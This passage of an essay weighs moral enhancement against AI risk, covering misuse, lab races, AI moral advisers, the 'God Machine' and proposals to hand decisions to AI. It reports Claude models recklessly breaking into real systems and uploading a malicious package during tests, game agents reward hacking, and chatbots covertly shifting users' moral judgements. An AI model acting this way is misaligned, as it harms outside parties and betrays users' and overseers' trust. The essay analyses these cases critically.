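Goldsmith objects that these habits of mind are very hard to change and that international cooperation usually takes decades to build. Wright replies that attitudes to AI can change fast. Within a few months, he says, the American government had begun talking to China about misuse of AI and arranged for the big companies to submit new models for voluntary review before release. He attributes both steps to alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. His example is encouraging, but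 it suggests that governments can act out of fear without any moral improvement.

Some people in the AI safety debate want to pause AI development, possibly for decades, while humans find ways to become more intelligent. They think people are too bad at philosophy and strategy to decide what to do with superhuman AI, and that even well-behaved systems could lead people into moral mistakes. Their proposal focuses on cognitive enhancement, which Persson and Savulescu warned about in 2008. A pause would remove part of that worry, because the smarter scientists would not be building more powerful AI in the meantime. But companies and governments would have to give up large gains for decades to maintain the pause, mostly for the sake of strangers and people not yet born. If they could do that, they would already have much of the restraint that Persson and Savulescu say they lack.

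### People who misuse AI

Misuse is the danger that best fits the original argument, because AI can give more people the power to do great harm. Wright says that existing models make it easier to build a biological weapon if the user can get around their safeguards. Safeguards are even easier to get around in open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

The change is already visible in cyberattacks. "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (CyberScoop, November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent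 nearly all of those it had seen.

Security can therefore make up for wider access without changing anyone's motives. In the earlier example, 10,000 people who each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using a catastrophic weapon created a risk of about 9.5%. If AI gave a million people the same weapon, the risk would be over 99.99%. To bring it back to 9.5%, moral enhancement would have to make each person a hundred times less likely to use the weapon. Defences that stopped 99 attacks out of 100 would have the same effect and wouldn't need the attackers' consent.

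Such strong defences may be realistic for software, which engineers can repair and update. They are much harder to build against an engineered virus, because a single successful attack might be enough. So the case for keeping the means away from people is strongest for biological weapons, and better motives among those who supply AI could help with this. If the managers of one company decided not to release a model that could help design a virus, they might keep it from millions of people. It is far easier to influence a few managers than every potential terrorist, though a law against releasing such models would not depend on the managers' kindness.

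AI also makes Torres's worry in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* more pressing, since it could give misguided idealists better weapons. Persson and Savulescu write in 2024 that if certain catastrophes were coming, it would be better for all human life to end painlessly first. They hope people can avoid both outcomes. But someone with stronger compassion and worse judgement might become convinced that such a catastrophe was inevitable and decide to end human life before it happened.

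### Companies in a race

AI companies resemble the herdsmen on the common pasture. Each has reason to keep going unless it can trust the others to slow down. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

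This is a small benefit for restraint that requires a considerable sacrifice, though the delay may have other benefits, such as better security at Anthropic. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research, and its competitors can carry on as before. A race might slow down more if everyone in it had better motives. Some companies presumably hurry because they want money or fame, and people who cared more about strangers might be more willing to wait.

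But altruists can race too. According to Wright, many people in Washington believe that America must win because China would otherwise use AI to impose its system of government on others. Wright sees little evidence that China wants this. But someone who sincerely believes that China does has a moral reason to go faster, and making that person more altruistic might make the race worse. A more accurate view of the rival and some way of checking what it is doing would help.

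Rules can provide the second of these. Wright notes that a huge AI training cluster is not very hard to spot, so a pause in training major new models would probably be the easiest kind of agreement to verify. Relatively few companies can train such models, whereas slowing climate change depends on billions of people. Binding rules would also protect companies from being punished for their caution. Wright recalls that OpenAI brought forward a release after the Chinese company DeepSeek produced an impressive model. He says that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety showed that OpenAI had skipped some of its usual procedures.

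Persson and Savulescu would not object to any of this, because they also want legal reform. They could add that leaders and voters need better motives to pass good rules. That is plausible, but fear for their own families may be enough to make people support a rule that slows everyone down. Moral enhancement would be most useful if the danger fell mainly on foreigners or later generations, whereas superhuman AI could endanger the people making the decisions.

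### When well-meaning makers fail

A system can also do harm that neither its makers nor its users want. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

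These incidents fit the 2024 paper's claim that mistakes with advanced technology can do harm without malice. They give much less support to moral enhancement as the remedy, since kind people also misconfigure computers. Persson and Savulescu have a partial answer. *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* counts strengthening conscientiousness as moral enhancement in a wider sense, and a more conscientious tester might have checked the connection again. But a company would probably achieve more by requiring a second person to confirm that the system is offline before any test starts, and it could adopt that rule immediately.

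The models' recklessness is a separate problem, and to solve it researchers need to know how to train models that stop when something looks wrong. A company that cared more about humanity might spend more on this research, but caring alone would not give it the knowledge. In this respect Harris's emphasis on knowledge suits AI better than Persson and Savulescu's emphasis on motives.

Human motives would matter most if alignment succeeded in making AI obedient, and least if nobody could control it, because a system that reliably did whatever its owner wanted would serve a selfish or partial owner just as well as a generous one. Wright also doubts that even a perfect alignment method would reach every system, because people could alter open-weight models as they liked.

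### Decades of research and years of warning

Even where better motives would help, biomedicine may not supply them in time. Persson and Savulescu accept that finding effective means "may take decades", and they think moral bioenhancement is likely to work best in children. If scientists already knew which genes to change and began in 2027, the first children would be adults in about 2045. Most of those who went on to run a government or an AI company would be much older when they did.

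Forecast timelines for AI are considerably shorter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil expects it to take longer. In a debate Patel published as "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

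On either view, genetic changes to children would come too late to affect who builds the first superhuman AI and how, but a drug for adults might not. Erdil gives a 50% chance that full automation comes after 2040, so a treatment discovered in the next ten years could still be useful. Persson and Savulescu could also point out that they want humanity to survive for many centuries, and that people will need good motives for as long as they control powerful technology. This is a fair reason to continue some research, but that research won't help anyone through the next few years.

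One way to save time would be to treat only the few people who make the important decisions. Goldsmith raises a version of this when he asks whether Wright expects a transformation in Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Wright thinks society as a whole would have to change, because there may always be politicians who gain by making people afraid of other groups. The leaders who most needed treatment would also be among the least likely to accept it, and a leader who became more trusting might be easier for an untreated rival to exploit. Oxytocin may also strengthen loyalty to one's own side, which would be especially harmful in a head of state during an AI race. Voters and company boards can already try to choose leaders of better character without a new drug.

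Another possibility is to use AI to speed up the research. It might find promising drugs much sooner and help scientists understand how they affect the brain. Trials would still take time, because researchers need to know whether people keep treating outsiders better for months or years, and AI would not make children grow up any faster. If nothing less than superhuman AI could do the work quickly enough, people would also have to build the dangerous technology before they became fit to handle it. A narrower system that was good at drug research but little else would largely avoid this, though it could also help somebody design a poison.

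## Using AI in place of biomedical moral enhancement

If biomedicine is too slow, AI might do some of what Persson and Savulescu hoped drugs would do, an idea Savulescu has explored with other co-authors. An AI could advise people, stop them from committing the worst acts, or take over the big decisions. As it takes over more decisions, outcomes depend less on ordinary people's motives and more on whoever builds it.

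### Advice from a machine

Savulescu and Maslen proposed a "moral AI" that would monitor its user, prompt her when a moral question came up and advise her on what to do. As Klincewicz (2016) describes it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, the user first weights a list of values, such as helping others, fairness and family, from 0 to 1. The AI then rates each possible action against each value, from 1 (fully upholds it) to −1 (fully compromises it), and uses the weights to recommend an action. It might also warn her that lack of sleep is affecting her judgement.

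Suppose a woman has £500 and can either give it to a malaria charity or pay for her niece's school trip. The simplest method is to multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results. With some invented ratings, it looks like this:

| Option | Helping others | Fairness | Family | Total with weights 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Total with weights 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
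| Niece's school trip | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The AI recommends the charity if she cares most about helping others, and the school trip if she cares most about her family. This could correct her ignorance about what the charity achieves, but it can't correct her partiality, because advice based on partial weights will also be partial. Savulescu and Maslen would also let the system adjust the weights to fit what the user does. If she said she wanted to help strangers but kept spending her money on relatives, the AI would gradually learn to recommend spending it on relatives.

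Giubilini and Savulescu developed the idea further in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who imagined an ideal observer that knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Their adviser would come as close to this ideal as it could while reasoning from the user's own principles. If she had never worked out her principles, it could ask her questions to find them. Moral experts would add filters, for example to stop it from recommending murder or theft.

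Giubilini and Savulescu also consider a user who tells the adviser to be strictly utilitarian, and so to aim for the most good overall. It would often tell her to give away most of her income. She might compromise by giving a third instead of a half, or decide that utilitarianism is too demanding. They count this as a strength because it makes people weigh their principles against their intuitions. But someone with weak altruism can always end the conflict by lowering her standards.

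Klincewicz thinks that advice based on the user's own values can't do much to make people morally better. He imagines John, a racist who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John's AI tells him that fairness, which he says he values highly, requires him to report the officer. John still does nothing, because he thinks Chinese people don't count. Klincewicz would prefer an AI that argued with John, using moral theories such as Kant's, so that he at least had to face the contradiction.

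Klincewicz admits that John would probably keep his racist beliefs even then. He mainly hopes that a well-designed AI could exploit people's tendency to sometimes trust machines more than they should. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the AI would persuade John rationally and not manipulate him. If John gives in because he overrates computers, an AI with worse values could influence him just as easily.

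In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) describe a gentler alternative from Lara and Deckers, who want an AI that questions the user as Socrates did. If the woman said that family comes first, it might ask whether she would accept that excuse from an official who gave jobs to his cousins. She would still make the decision herself and would get some practice in moral reasoning. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, other scholars also want advisers to encourage reflection rather than act as moral authorities. But she could reach the right answer and still not send the money.

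Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge this gap, writing that emotions provide the "indispensable link between moral judgment and moral action". They suggest adding sensors to warn people when their physical state is likely to make them act badly. One study found that low blood sugar was associated with more aggression between spouses, so the adviser might suggest postponing an argument until after dinner. Such warnings could help people who lose their temper, but not those who don't care about acting morally.

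Erler and Müller compare tools of this kind to a calculator, which gives you the right answer without making you better at mathematics. By Persson and Savulescu's definition, too, better advice is not moral enhancement unless it strengthens the motive to act on it. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that an adviser could use personal stories and games to engage people's empathy. If the effect lasted, this might count as moral enhancement, since Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, say that enhancing sympathy means making people able to feel more of it in response to reasons for it. But a moving story about one sick child could leave people as insensitive as before to the number of people suffering.

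### What happens when people take the advice

People can already ask language models for moral advice, and some of it seems good. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* cites earlier findings that these models can give high-quality ethical advice in response to a single prompt. In its pilot study, people compared GPT-4's answers to twenty dilemmas from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist" with those of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. But useful advice may not change the people who receive it, so experiments on persuasion matter more here.

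In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them. They discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control agent that had no such instructions. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, while the control agent had no effect. The persuasive chatbot's effects ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations (psychologists usually call 0.8 large) and had grown to between 1.04 and 2.07 two weeks later.

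This is striking for such short conversations, but the study was small and measured how people rate scenarios rather than how they behave. Participants' views about punishment also didn't shift. Even if their behaviour did change, the result would be as worrying as it is encouraging, because the chatbot could relax people's standards as well as raise them. Participants didn't realise that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and they found it no more convincing than the control agent.

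*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also reports that language models influenced people's moral inclinations in two preregistered studies with random assignment. The researchers did not examine which people were easiest to influence. This is a large gap for Persson and Savulescu's purposes, because an adviser that mostly influenced people who were already thoughtful would have little effect on dangerous people.

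Other evidence suggests that the influence may fade. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, found that robot advisers swayed moral judgements as effectively as human advisers, but that people often moved back towards their original preferences after hearing different advice. Perhaps the chatbot's influence lasted because nobody presented the opposing view. If so, consulting several competing advisers would be safer than everyone relying on the same one.

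Klincewicz's hope that people will trust a machine's moral arguments more than a person's also looks doubtful. In *A moral Turing test*, people often couldn't tell whether a human or a language model had written a moral justification. They tended to prefer the AI's judgements in more complex scenarios, but agreed more with justifications they believed came from humans, whoever had written them. An AI might therefore persuade John more easily by hiding that it is an AI, which would make the manipulation worse.

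### A guardian that stops the worst acts

An adviser can't stop somebody who ignores it. In 2012, Savulescu and Persson imagined a computer called the God Machine that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea, without their noticing. It doesn't interfere with petty theft, because Savulescu and Persson think interference is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse.

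The God Machine would deal with malevolence far better than any drug. In the earlier example of 100,000 people with a catastrophic weapon, it would cut the chance that anyone would deliberately use the weapon to zero, and giving the weapon to a million more people would not raise that chance. It would do much less about climate change, because it intervenes only to prevent grave wrongs, and taking a single flight or eating a single steak is not a grave wrong.

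In 2016 Persson and Savulescu accepted that a mechanism like this is not moral enhancement, because it takes away people's ability to do wrong without making them want to do right. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, accuses them of backpedalling, because in 2008 they wanted enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody used weapons of mass destruction, but now they talked only about improving motivation. They had defended improving motivation before 2016, but Harris is right that there is a difficulty, since better motives can't ensure that nobody will attack and the mechanism that could ensure it leaves people's motives unchanged.

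Harris also objects that being good means choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that if you want to stay in a room and don't know the door is locked, you stay freely, for the same reasons as you would if it were unlocked. Likewise, they argue, someone who never considers murder deserves as much credit with the God Machine running as without it. Harris answers that if a government secretly cancelled your passport, you would lose something even if you never tried to travel.

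Harris's passport example shows that an unused option can be worth having. It doesn't show that people who stay at home do so unfreely, and an option to torture people is worth very little. Persson and Savulescu add that people could still learn from lesser wrongs such as tax evasion, and would keep wide freedom. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who asks why a child should suffer so that people can know good and evil. Specker and colleagues quote the original God Machine paper as saying that any loss of freedom "would be outweighed" by the absence of victims. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, likewise thinks critics still have to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than people behaving well.

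The harder question is whether anyone could trust the machine. Harris thinks it would have to think for itself and might then reach monstrous conclusions. For instance, it might decide that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer future children to have neither. The example is far-fetched, but a system that follows its instructions in ways nobody intended is a familiar problem in AI.

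Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine. Some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people who don't consent, would be permanently forbidden, and others would be permanently permitted. If members of the assembly were about to change either category, the machine would change their minds. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing out that Hitler came to power democratically. Their examples of forbidden acts are hard to dispute, but a Victorian assembly might have permanently forbidden homosexual sex, and nobody could ever have corrected the mistake.

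Harris compares life under the God Machine to slavery. Persson and Savulescu call this an exaggeration because the machine, like the law, would restrict people only slightly. But Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his kindly master never interferes with him, because the master still has the power to do so. Whoever could reprogram the God Machine would have the same power over everyone.

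Persson and Savulescu doubt that the God Machine will ever exist. AI companies already use a much milder safeguard when they train models to refuse to help build weapons. These refusals deny people help without altering their minds, so Harris's worry about freedom hardly applies. They also protect much less than the God Machine would, because people can get around them.

### Handing over the decisions

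The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought, and argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. On the essay's view of human nature, which is close to Persson and Savulescu's, people care about a few causes that move them but not much about doing what is right in general. Even those who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change what they do. Bentham's Bulldog therefore thinks AI advice wouldn't be enough. If a superintelligent AI told people that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously, most would probably ignore it.

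According to the essay, AI could be more virtuous than people because its makers can build it with moral aims, whereas evolution had no such aims in shaping humans. AI could also be cleverer and faster. The AIs in charge should keep examining moral arguments and revising their views, so that they don't lock in the mistakes of the twenty-first century. They should follow any objective moral truths that exist. If there are none, they should find a compromise among the views that people would hold after careful reflection.

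Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on such a compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without such guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, or less than 1% of the best. These guesses rest largely on the prospect of filling space with vast numbers of happy digital minds, so a reader who cares less about creating extra happy beings will see less to gain from giving up human control.

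Before the handover, people would need strong evidence that the AIs were not secretly scheming, had stable preferences, and were much more intelligent than humans and good at philosophy. The AIs would also have to prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. Humans might keep the solar system and let AIs decide what to do with the rest of space.

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that intelligence alone would not make such an AI good. Some people think a superintelligence would be excellent at moral reasoning, and so would see that turning the world into paperclips was pointless. Dung replies that it might see this and not care. If it wanted only paperclips, giving up that goal would mean fewer paperclips, so it would normally have no reason to change.

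Dung also rejects an argument from moral philosophy that a superintelligence would want to act morally. Its premises are that there are moral truths a superintelligence would know, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung answers that the second premise only limits what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A machine that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone would not have made a sincere moral judgement, but the premise does not rule out such a machine.

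Current AI gives some support to Dung's view. Programs trained to earn points in video games have learned to move in circles collecting rewards instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether a system able to handle a wide range of real tasks could be trained towards just any goal.

Persson and Savulescu made the same point about people when they told Harris that knowing what is right doesn't make you want to do it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that alignment must come first, so Dung's argument doesn't refute the proposal, but it does weaken some of the proposed tests. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and an AI that didn't care about morality might pass that test easily. The case for a handover therefore depends mostly on evidence about the AIs' motives. Bentham's Bulldog would already prefer Claude's decisions to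 those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. But some Claude models recklessly broke into outside systems during security tests, which is a reason to wait.

Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to an amateur's veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But in chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning. If an AI recommended something that nearly everyone found appalling, people would have no result to check it against. Persuading people to hand over power is also a problem. If they would ignore the AI's moral advice, they are unlikely to give it authority for moral reasons. They might do so to become richer or safer, but then they would probably choose an AI that served their own interests.

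Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, would rather enhance humans gradually. Agar warned in 2010 that radically enhanced humans could become a hostile overclass. Hughes thinks this fear fits superintelligent machines much better, because people would still be under the rule of a power they can't understand, even if it meant well. A woman with a brain implant for dementia, by contrast, still votes, pays taxes and loves her family. Hughes would consider machines for citizenship only as they earned people's trust, which he calls a conservative immigration policy.

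Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they would make nearly all decisions. Hughes's caution about this seems wise, because if people could copy digital minds cheaply, whoever owned the most computers might be able to create a voting majority. Hughes's trust in familiar human beings is less convincing. Persson and Savulescu are worried about the sort of people who vote, pay taxes and love their families, and an implant for dementia wouldn't make them care more about strangers. Hughes himself evidently doesn't think being human is enough to justify trust, since he describes today's billionaires as dangerous posthumans.

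### Who chooses the machine's values

Using AI does not avoid the bootstrapping problem, because people who are not morally enhanced would have to build the AI and decide what it should value. Giubilini and Savulescu think an AI adviser has one advantage over a drug, because people can judge a machine from the outside more easily than they can judge a change in their own character. But they admit that the user would judge the adviser by the same values she gave it. A prejudiced user would therefore probably be satisfied with an adviser that shared her prejudices.

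Erler and Müller warn that a company could program the adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company. They suggest independent certification, and want the adviser to justify every recommendation in detail. Both would help. Users' own complaints would be a poor safeguard, because the people in the chatbot experiment didn't notice that anyone was steering them.

A user can at least ignore an AI adviser or ask another one, but a society could not correct the God Machine's permanent lists. Bentham's Bulldog hopes an early handover of power to AIs could be reversed through a legal process, but that process would work only if the AIs respected it.

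Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that governments should hand over power only if the leading AIs from several companies agree on the plan. This would make it harder for one company to make the plan serve its own interests. But it wouldn't catch a mistake that all the AIs shared, and they could well share mistakes if their makers train them on similar text with similar methods. The governments would also have to put humanity's interests ahead of their own countries' when they set the rules, and Persson and Savulescu doubt that voters would let them.
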